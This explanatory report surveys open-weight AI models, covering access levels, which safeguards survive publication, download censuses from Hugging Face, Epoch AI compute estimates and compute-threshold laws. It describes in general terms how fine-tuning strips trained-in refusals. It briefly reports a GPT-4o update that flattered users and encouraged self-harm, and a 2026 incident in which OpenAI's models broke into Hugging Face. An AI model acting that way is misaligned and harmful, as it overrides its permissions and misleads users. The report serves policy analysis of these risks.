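# Counting and Tracking Open-Weight AI Models: Releases, Capability Levels and the Reach of Safety Controls

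## What open-weight models are and what governments want to know about them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama 2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot are examples. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only through an interface that its developer controls. Governments care about the difference because many ways to stop misuse work only while somebody controls access to the model. Officials and researchers therefore try to measure how many open-weight models there are, how capable the best ones have become, and how long they take to match closed models.

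### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as a string of numbers, combines them with stored numbers called weights through multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text.

A model's weights start at more or less random values, and training adjusts them. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and a training program compares the prediction with the real word and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, was trained on 8 million web pages. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) reports that the largest version of LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens,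 which are pieces of words.

Running the finished model is called inference. The weights no longer change, and the model repeats the same calculation for each new fragment of the answer. A developer's spending on training therefore produces a file of numbers. At two bytes each, LLaMA's 65 billion weights take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Publishing the weights means putting that file where anyone can copy it.

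*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), identifies three consequences of publishing a model's weights. People can customise the model in ways its developer never planned, usually with far less skill and computing power than training a new one would take. The developer can no longer control or see what users do with it. Users can also run the model on their own or rented machines without sending data to the developer, which suits hospitals and banks but leaves that use unmonitored.

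### Degrees of access

There are several arrangements between publishing a model's file and keeping it secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, sorts these arrangements under six labels. The examples come from data Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Label | What the public can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (unrestricted) | Download the weights and use them freely | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) |
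| Open weights (restricted use) | Download the weights; the licence limits some uses | Gemma 4 31B (Google DeepMind) |
| Open weights (non-commercial) | Download the weights; the licence forbids commercial use | Baichuan1-7B (Baichuan) |
| API access | Send requests from other software through a programming interface (API), and sometimes use a hosted service too | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted access (no API) | Use the model only through the developer's own service | Inflection-1 (Inflection AI) |
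| Unreleased | Nothing | AI Co-Mathematician (Google DeepMind) |

The top three rows are all open-weight models. They differ in their licences, which restrain only people who respect them or can be sued; NTIA notes that use restrictions can be hard to enforce. The open-weight label applies to individual models rather than companies. Alibaba published the weights of an updated Qwen3-235B in July 2025, but in September it released its larger Qwen3-Max only through an API. Epoch AI has filled in the access field for 77% of its 3,731 records, so anyone who uses the database to count open-weight models has to decide how to treat the other 23%.

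"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though the press and many developers use it for any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has an Open Source AI Definition. It requires a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The training data itself can stay private (BigDATAwire, 2024).

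Llama 2 fails this test on two counts, since Epoch AI lists its weights under restricted use and its training code as unreleased. Most frontier models called open source fail it too, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The missing code and data seriously hinder anyone trying to learn how a model came to behave as it does, but they hardly matter for control, because a person who holds the weights can run and alter the model without them.

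### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers use two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for help with a break-in. System-level safeguards are added around a hosted model. They can include a classifier (a second, smaller model) that screens prompts and answers and blocks dangerous ones, staff who look for patterns of abuse, customer identity checks, and the power to close accounts.

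System-level safeguards no longer bind the user once a model's weights are published. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a developer can ship a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it switched off. Monitoring and account bans disappear because there are no accounts. Watermarks that a provider adds to a model's output on its server are also lost.

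Model-level safeguards come with the downloaded file and apply to anyone who uses the model unmodified. But they are stored in the weights, which the user can change. A short further round of training on new examples (fine-tuning) can undo a refusal that the developer trained in. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets accidentally weakened a model's safety training. No trained-in safeguard withstands enough data and fine-tuning, so defenders can only hope to make removal more difficult. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems more robust, because the model then lacks the knowledge as well as the willingness. Such filtering has sharply reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, but one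 attempt on gpt-oss achieved little.

Users of closed models also find prompts that bypass the safeguards, and some have removed protections through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. But the developer of a closed model can notice this and respond, an ability it would lose by publishing the weights.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show the difference. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI withdrew the update and restored an earlier version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. There is no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing their copies. If OpenAI found a flaw, it could publish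 a corrected version, but people would have to choose to install it.

A platform can delete its copy of a model, but NTIA notes that people who already have the file can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Removal still slows a model's spread. A model is harder to get once the main hosts drop it, and the largest models usually need commercial data centres to run, so takedown requests can be sent to those centres' operators.

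The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open weights give users a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. A company that builds a product on a closed model can't count on this.

### Number, capability level and lag

If a release cannot be undone, measurements are most useful before it happens. Three quantities recur in official documents and research. The number of models shows how much a regulator has to inspect. The capability level, usually a score on a set of tests, measures how much the best open-weight models can do, for good or harm. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching the same level.

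The capability gap, a measure related to the lag, is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date. These measures do not always rise and fall together, as the example below shows. Its figures are invented and assume a single test scored from 0 to 100, with a new best open-weight model on each date.

| Date | Open-weight releases in past year | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Capability gap | When a closed model first reached the open-weight score | Lag |
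|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year 1 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 10 points | 1 July, year 0 | 6 months |
| 1 January, year 2 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 20 points | 1 September, year 1 | 4 months |
| 1 January, year 3 | 500 | 75 | 92 | 17 points | 1 October, year 1 | 15 months |

In the first year, developers publish fewer models than before, but the best one is much stronger. The gap doubles while the lag shrinks, because closed models gained those last 20 points in only four months. In the following year, releases multiply, though most are perhaps small variations on older models, and the best score barely rises. The gap narrows but the lag nearly quadruples, because closed models have almost stopped improving. A headline that open models are "catching up" could therefore be true or false for the same year, depending on the measure used. Epoch AI publishes both measures for real models. For January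 to May 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points on its own index.

### How officials came to track open weights

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it urged governments to monitor the spread of AI and measure how its capabilities progressed. It withheld the full model's weights for fear that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and published a much smaller version instead. It then released larger versions over time so that people could study each before the next, an approach it called staged release. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters, arguing that many others could already train a model as capable.

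Nine months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI published the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. However, a partner institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's report is weak evidence about open release in general, because it covers one modest model over a few months and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

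In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA's weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers it approved case by case. Within days, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan and copies spread by BitTorrent, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* recounts. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak when asked about it. Meta also sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright takedown request. The leak made LLaMA an open-weight model in practice, despite the restrictions in its licence.

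On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They acknowledged that open models help research and competition, and asked how many researchers Meta had approved to use LLaMA, what it had done to prevent the model from spreading, and what steps it had taken to track "the distribution, repurposing, and end use of LLaMA". The last question is fair, but a developer can answer it only partly, for the reasons above.

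In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments, received 332, and published its findings in July 2024. It assessed the risks that open weights add to those already posed by closed models and other existing technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor these risks, but acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to do so.

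Under NTIA's *Recommendations*, officials should choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator, and prepare responses in case one is crossed. Closed models serve as an early warning, because what they can do now suggests what open-weight models will do later. NTIA calls this lag the "policymaking runway", the time in which a restriction could still work, since a capability may be impossible to remove once it has appeared in open weights. NTIA also warned against relying on model size alone. The executive order had described the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters, but Meta's Llama 3 8B, too small to qualify, soon beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

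NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers have built or released the models in question. A long lag between closed and open models would reduce this risk, because officials could get the evidence from closed models first. With a lag of a few months, they would have to test the closed model, agree on what the result means and act on it before the next open release.

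Several organizations now track open-weight models. AISI has tested the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023 and published its first estimate of the open-weight lag in that field in July 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government institute, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the same month, and Stanford University's AI Index counts significant models by country. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) draws on the work of both. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models each week and adds others by hand. It has also measured the lag repeatedly since 2025, most recently in October 2026 for cyber capabilities. Independent researchers also compare open and closed models, some using private tests whose questions no developer has seen.

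## Counts of models on public repositories

The simplest way to measure open-weight AI is to count published models, and most such counts come from Hugging Face. In August 2026 the platform held 2.96 million public model repositories. Very few of them contain what a regulator would consider a new model, so most of the work in a census is deciding which repositories to exclude.

### What a repository holds

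A repository is a folder with its own web page. A typical model repository contains one or more weight files, a small configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a model card, which is a page of text about the model. The repository's owner may be a company publishing a new model or a hobbyist who has converted someone else's model to another file format.

Hugging Face also keeps a short structured record, or metadata, for each repository. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, list its main fields: the model's owner and name, its creation date, its likes and downloads, the task it performs, the software library it works with, and a set of tags. Tags can give the model's licence, its languages and the model it derives from. Creation dates are reliable only from 2 March 2022, because Hugging Face gave every older model that same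 date.

Researchers take a census of Hugging Face with a program that requests the list of models through the site's programming interface, up to 1,000 at a time, and saves every record. Laufer and colleagues collected 1.86 million records this way, then fetched the model cards one by one. Only 67% of the models had a card, and the median card was 238 words long.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

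A plain count gives equal weight to a model that nobody opened and one that millions of people use, so researchers usually look at downloads too. A large model comes in many files, and counting each file would turn one download into dozens. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company counts only requests to its servers for certain files, by default the configuration file. A request counts even if it is only for information about the file and not the file itself.

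This can overcount or undercount downloads. Automated software tests may fetch the same model repeatedly. Under a special rule for GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into a single file for use on personal computers, every file counts, so copying a repository with several GGUF files registers several downloads. But a repository without a recognised configuration file can show zero downloads even though people have fetched its weights, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* Users have also seen all-time totals fall from one day to the next, and outsiders cannot tell whether that is a correction or a fault.

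### Five years of downloads

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, avoided some of these problems by using Hugging Face's internal logs, which they could access because several of them work there. The logs give weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. According to a revised version of the paper, each user counts for at most one download per model per day. The researchers then dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 of the platform's 1.88 million models but 97.6% of all downloads. The paper reports analysing 2.2 billion downloads, although its introduction also gives a figure of 1.7 billion "unique" downloads for the platform.

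Metadata often lacks details such as how a developer trained a model, so four trained annotators labeled 2,875 models by hand. These were all the models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week of the period, and together they accounted for 49.6% of downloads. An expert checked about a tenth of the labels and found every field at least 90% accurate.

The shares below are of downloads in this annotated sample, not of models.

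| | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Models from unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Quantised models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Mean size of a downloaded model (parameters) | 215 million | 827 million | 1.76 billion | 20.8 billion |

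Until late 2022, three American companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Most of these downloads were of small models that classify text or images, or turn them into numbers for a search engine, and few were of anything like a chatbot. Thousands of hobbyists then began publishing their own variations on Stable Diffusion, an image generator released with open weights. Even in 2025, models that generate text accounted for only about a fifth of downloads.

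For their national rankings, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because software keeps downloading old models long after people have stopped choosing them. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China's share of downloads was 17.1% and that of the United States was 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together accounted for 14%.

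Longpre and colleagues also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each developer's market share and adds the results. A market with one developer scores 1, and a market with ten equal developers scores 0.1. The index fell as hobbyists arrived and began to rise again in 2025, mainly because of the Chinese developers.

The paper's headline figure for growth in mean model size is a 17-fold increase. It describes this in one place as a comparison with 2020, but its table shows that the figure compares 2025 with all earlier years together. Against the average for 2022 and earlier, the mean has grown almost 100-fold. A few enormous models pull the mean up, however. The median downloaded model grew only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, which is less than a gigabyte at two bytes per parameter.

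Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory, which helps people run large models. Groups that repackage models rather than train them do much of this work. Three of these groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models.

The fall in disclosure is probably real but overstated. For a model made from another model, the annotators considered only the data that its maker had added, and if the page mentioned none, they marked the data as "not disclosed". Under that rule, a quantised copy of a fully documented model counts as "not disclosed". Quantised models rose from 1% to 12% of downloads in two years, so some of the decline comes from the rule rather than from developers disclosing less.

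### Where the 2.7 billion downloads come from

The Decoder's article on the paper, *China wins the open model race*, includes a table that lists 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models in 2025, or 44.2% of the total. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted worldwide over five years.

The 2.7 billion and 2.2 billion download figures come from the same project but count different things. The 2.7 billion covers every recorded request in 2025 for Chinese models in their first year. It comes from the researchers' public dashboard, which relies on Hugging Face's published totals. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) explains that those totals include repeated downloads by the same user. The 2.2 billion counts each user once a day per model.

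A single model can have a very large number of repeat downloads. One small model for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion public downloads in the first seven months of 2026, equal to about 70% of the paper's total for all models over five years.

A footnote in the paper describes the dashboard's results as only "slightly different", which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese share of 44% in one and 17% in the other. Repeated downloads of small Qwen models probably explain part of the difference. Another part arises because the 17% is based on who uploaded each model, so when lmstudio-community repackages a Qwen model, its downloads are counted as "international or online" instead of Chinese. The two figures also cover different months.

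Two other tallies are on the higher side. Hugging Face's Spring 2026 report (Hugging Face, 2026) gives Chinese models 41% of downloads over the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models and excludes other kinds of model, such as image generators and classifiers. The shares in the last row below are calculated from its totals of 1.15 billion downloads for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe.

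| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | One download per user, model and day; models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | All requests in 2025 for models in their first year | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of about 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

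China leads in all four, so the order is fairly safe. The size of the lead depends almost entirely on the counting rule.

### The 2026 counts

In its Spring 2026 report, published in March, Hugging Face counts 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. It also says that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. The figure of 200 appears to be a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage of downloads for their 2,875 annotated models, each of which had been in the top 200 in some week. If so, the share of models would be about 0.15%, not 0.01%.

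Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026) puts the number of models on the Hugging Face Hub at 2.96 million, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year. According to a summary in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. No model published in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded, 13 of which date from 2022.

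The largest open models keep getting larger. In almost every month of 2026, the largest release came from a Chinese developer and had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Governments are most concerned about these models, which make up a very small share of downloads.

The summer report also finds that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with at least 200. A year earlier, Longpre and colleagues found 851,000. Lifetime totals should rarely fall, so the two counts must define a download differently or cover different periods. Removing repeats can't explain the gap, because it would have made the earlier number smaller. The two counts therefore can't be used to show a trend.

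### Derivatives and family trees

Most of the growth in repositories comes from people adapting existing models. An uploader can tag a new version with the name of its parent model and state whether it is a fine-tune, a quantised copy, a merge of several models, or an adapter, which is a small add-on file of extra weights. Researchers can use these tags to trace which models were derived from which.

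Laufer and colleagues traced the family trees of models across the whole platform. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 147 repositories over five generations. IBM's original has five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies as direct descendants, and only two of the fine-tunes have descendants of their own. Counting repositories would give 147 models, though IBM trained only one from scratch.

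The trees also show that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms, and that model cards tend to become shorter. A developer who relies on a licence to limit what people do with its model therefore has reason to worry that those limits may not carry over to models further down the tree.

All of this depends on uploaders declaring the parent model. A fine-tune without the tag looks like an original model. Researchers are working on ways to infer the missing links, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that each model has exactly one parent and that no generation is missing from the collection. Neither assumption always holds on Hugging Face, where people merge models, delete them and keep intermediate versions private.

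Multiple parents also complicate download statistics. When Longpre and colleagues credit a derivative's downloads to its original developer, they follow only the first parent listed, so the other models in a merge receive no credit.

Counts of derivatives vary with the definition. In the spring Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. By August the narrower count had reached 151,448, with Google's models next at 82,506, according to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day during those months. Many are only format conversions. Of 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen models, the Qwen team published 54.

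Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions and anything downloaded five times or fewer. In their data, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Their filter is also imperfect, and they attribute an odd jump in June 2024 to spam.

These exclusions partly make sense for safety purposes. A quantised copy mostly behaves like its parent, but a fine-tune may no longer refuse harmful requests, so one family can contain some models that need separate testing among hundreds that don't.

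### How fast the number doubles

A doubling time is a common way to express growth. With a first total N₁, a later total N₂ and t months between them, and assuming steady exponential growth, it is

T = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁)

Hugging Face's two totals for 2026, 2.43 million and 2.96 million models, are about seven months apart. At that rate, the number of models doubles in about 25 months (7 × ln 2 ÷ ln(2.96 ÷ 2.43)). Starting from the 1.88 million that Longpre and colleagues found in August 2025, twelve months before the second total, gives a doubling time of 18 months. Either growth slowed in 2026 or the two censuses differ slightly in what they include.

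Filtering changes the doubling time only if the filtered share changes over time. If straight copies make up a tenth of repositories on both dates, removing them lowers both totals but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Removing quantised versions would change it, because their number is growing quickly. Repositories that declare the GGUF format grew by 464% in those seven months, a doubling time of under three months. Those that declare Transformers, the platform's most common software library, grew by only 16%, a doubling time of about 33 months.

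Nobody has published counts for two dates with all the junk removed, so the example below applies invented shares to Hugging Face's real totals.

| Repositories left | Share kept, January | Share kept, August | January | August | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 2,430,000 | 2,960,000 | 25 months |
| Without straight copies | 90% | 90% | 2,187,000 | 2,664,000 | 25 months |
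| Also without quantised versions | 75% | 70% | 1,822,500 | 2,072,000 | 38 months |
| Also without unused uploads | 11% | 10% | 267,300 | 296,000 | 48 months |

The count falls by nine-tenths and the doubling time nearly doubles. However, the last step, a lifetime download threshold, makes recent growth look weaker than it is, because a model uploaded in July has had little time to reach 200 downloads. Comparing downloads over a fixed period, such as each model's first 90 days, would be fairer.

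### What a census misses

Counts from Hugging Face miss meaningful traffic on ModelScope, another model-sharing platform, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge. The counts also miss copies that people pass directly to one another, as they did with LLaMA. Longpre and colleagues' history leaves out models that their owners had deleted or made private by the time of the study, even if they were once popular.

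A single download may also lead to heavy use. A company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and run it for millions of customers, while a badly configured test script can download a model every hour without ever running it.

The largest omission from repository counts is capability. A trillion-parameter model such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 takes up one repository, and so does an adapter that makes an image generator draw in a particular style. Lambert and Brand's list is closer to what a regulator would want because it is meant to include every prominent open language model since ChatGPT. It has about 1,500 entries, or roughly one for every 2,000 repositories on Hugging Face. But it sorts models by parameter count, which NTIA warned against relying on alone. The amount of computation used in training is a better indicator of capability, but none of the standard metadata fields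 that Laufer and colleagues describe records it.

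## Databases of training compute and the legal thresholds built on it

Outsiders usually have to estimate how much computation went into training a model, and Epoch AI's database is the largest public collection of such estimates. The European Union (EU) sets a legal threshold for training computation at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. Most of the strong open-weight models with published estimates appear to fall below both thresholds.

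### What Epoch AI's database includes

The database is tiny compared with Hugging Face. It held 3,545 models in June 2026 and more than 3,700 in November. Each entry needs reliable documentation and must describe a model that somebody really trained. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, staff mark a model as notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
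- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance, or equal importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The cost test gets harder to meet as the field spends more. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, its open-weight model of December 2024, at about $5.6 million. Once any model has cost more than $560 million to train, a model that cheap fails the cost test. It can still qualify on performance if someone at Epoch AI identifies it.

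When a model family has several versions, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most compute. The database therefore leaves out most of the derivatives on Hugging Face, including fine-tunes that remove a model's refusals. Prominent models usually appear within days of release, but others can take months.

Epoch AI's *Overview* also defines "frontier" by compute, counting a model if its training compute ranked among the ten largest when it came out. A model trained with little compute cannot qualify, however well it performs.

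### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. When a model reads a token, it multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Training then adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and costs about twice as much. The total is six operations per weight per token:

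training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many separate blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

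Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* also describes a hardware-based method, which multiplies the time the chips ran by their peak speed and by the share of that peak they achieved, typically 30–50%. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, on Nvidia H800 chips that can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. That gives 2.9 to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in line with the first method. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, and using that peak would double the estimate. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because hardware estimates usually depend on a guess about the share of peak speed achieved.

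Developers of closed models often publish neither token counts nor chip-hours. When they don't, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that would usually produce the closed model's score. The estimate will be too high if the developer has found a more efficient way to train. Because these estimates derive from benchmark scores, Epoch AI tells researchers to leave them out of studies of how compute relates to such scores.

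### How far off the estimates could be

Epoch AI gives each record one confidence label. It expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one for "Confident", a factor of 10 for "Likely" and a factor of 31 for "Speculative", each with 90% confidence. The label reflects the least certain of the record's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests.

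The labels are not entirely consistent. *Estimation* uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative figure, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. But Epoch AI labeled GPT-4 "Likely" in the data it published in May 2026.

Many recent models have no compute estimate in those data. The field is blank for the closed models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

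### The laws that use a compute threshold

| Rule | Threshold | Treatment of open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Lighter duties below the threshold for models under a free and open-source licence; none above it | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No exemption | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | No exemption | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
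| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ operations | Exempted published weights, and closed models weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Rescinded in May 2025 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company behind it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The company can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on grounds such as its capabilities or its number of business users.

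If a model is below the threshold, a company that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify, which excludes many models with downloadable weights from the exemption.

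The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also cover people who modify a model, who as a rough rule take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on a billion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.007% of what DeepSeek used to train it. Someone could therefore remove a model's safety training while staying far below that limit.

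California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the same developer. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

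New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) if the computing cost of making it exceeded $5 million. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

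A compute threshold is only one limit on what these laws cover. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

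Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, and a federal bill it drafted uses that figure. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects in a post that the bill would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He puts leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He thinks costs that are minor for a large laboratory could hold back a small one.

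### An export rule tied to the best open model

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Published weights were exempt, since anyone abroad could already download them. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, because restricting its export would achieve little if foreigners could download a better one for free.

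Under this rule, a strong enough open release anywhere in the world would have loosened American controls on closed models. How often that happened would have depended heavily on how officials measured a model's power. Kimi K2.5, for example, was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the rule's starting point of 10²⁶, so it would have changed nothing if officials had measured training compute. If they had used test scores instead, it could have freed some closed models from the controls, even ones that used many times more compute.

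In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. In June 2026, it restricted two closed models by name. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that the department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. A developer of open-weight models cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded.

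### Testing the thresholds on real models

The table below uses Epoch AI's data from May 2026. Compute is in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU's threshold is 10 and the American states' threshold is 100. The ranges are based on the confidence labels. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Access | Compute | 90% range | Chance of exceeding the EU threshold | ECI |
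|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 21 | 2.1–210 | 70% | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 33 | 3.3–330 | 80% | 142 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 66 | 2.1–2,000 | 82% | 150 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 500 | 16–16,000 | 97% | 147 |
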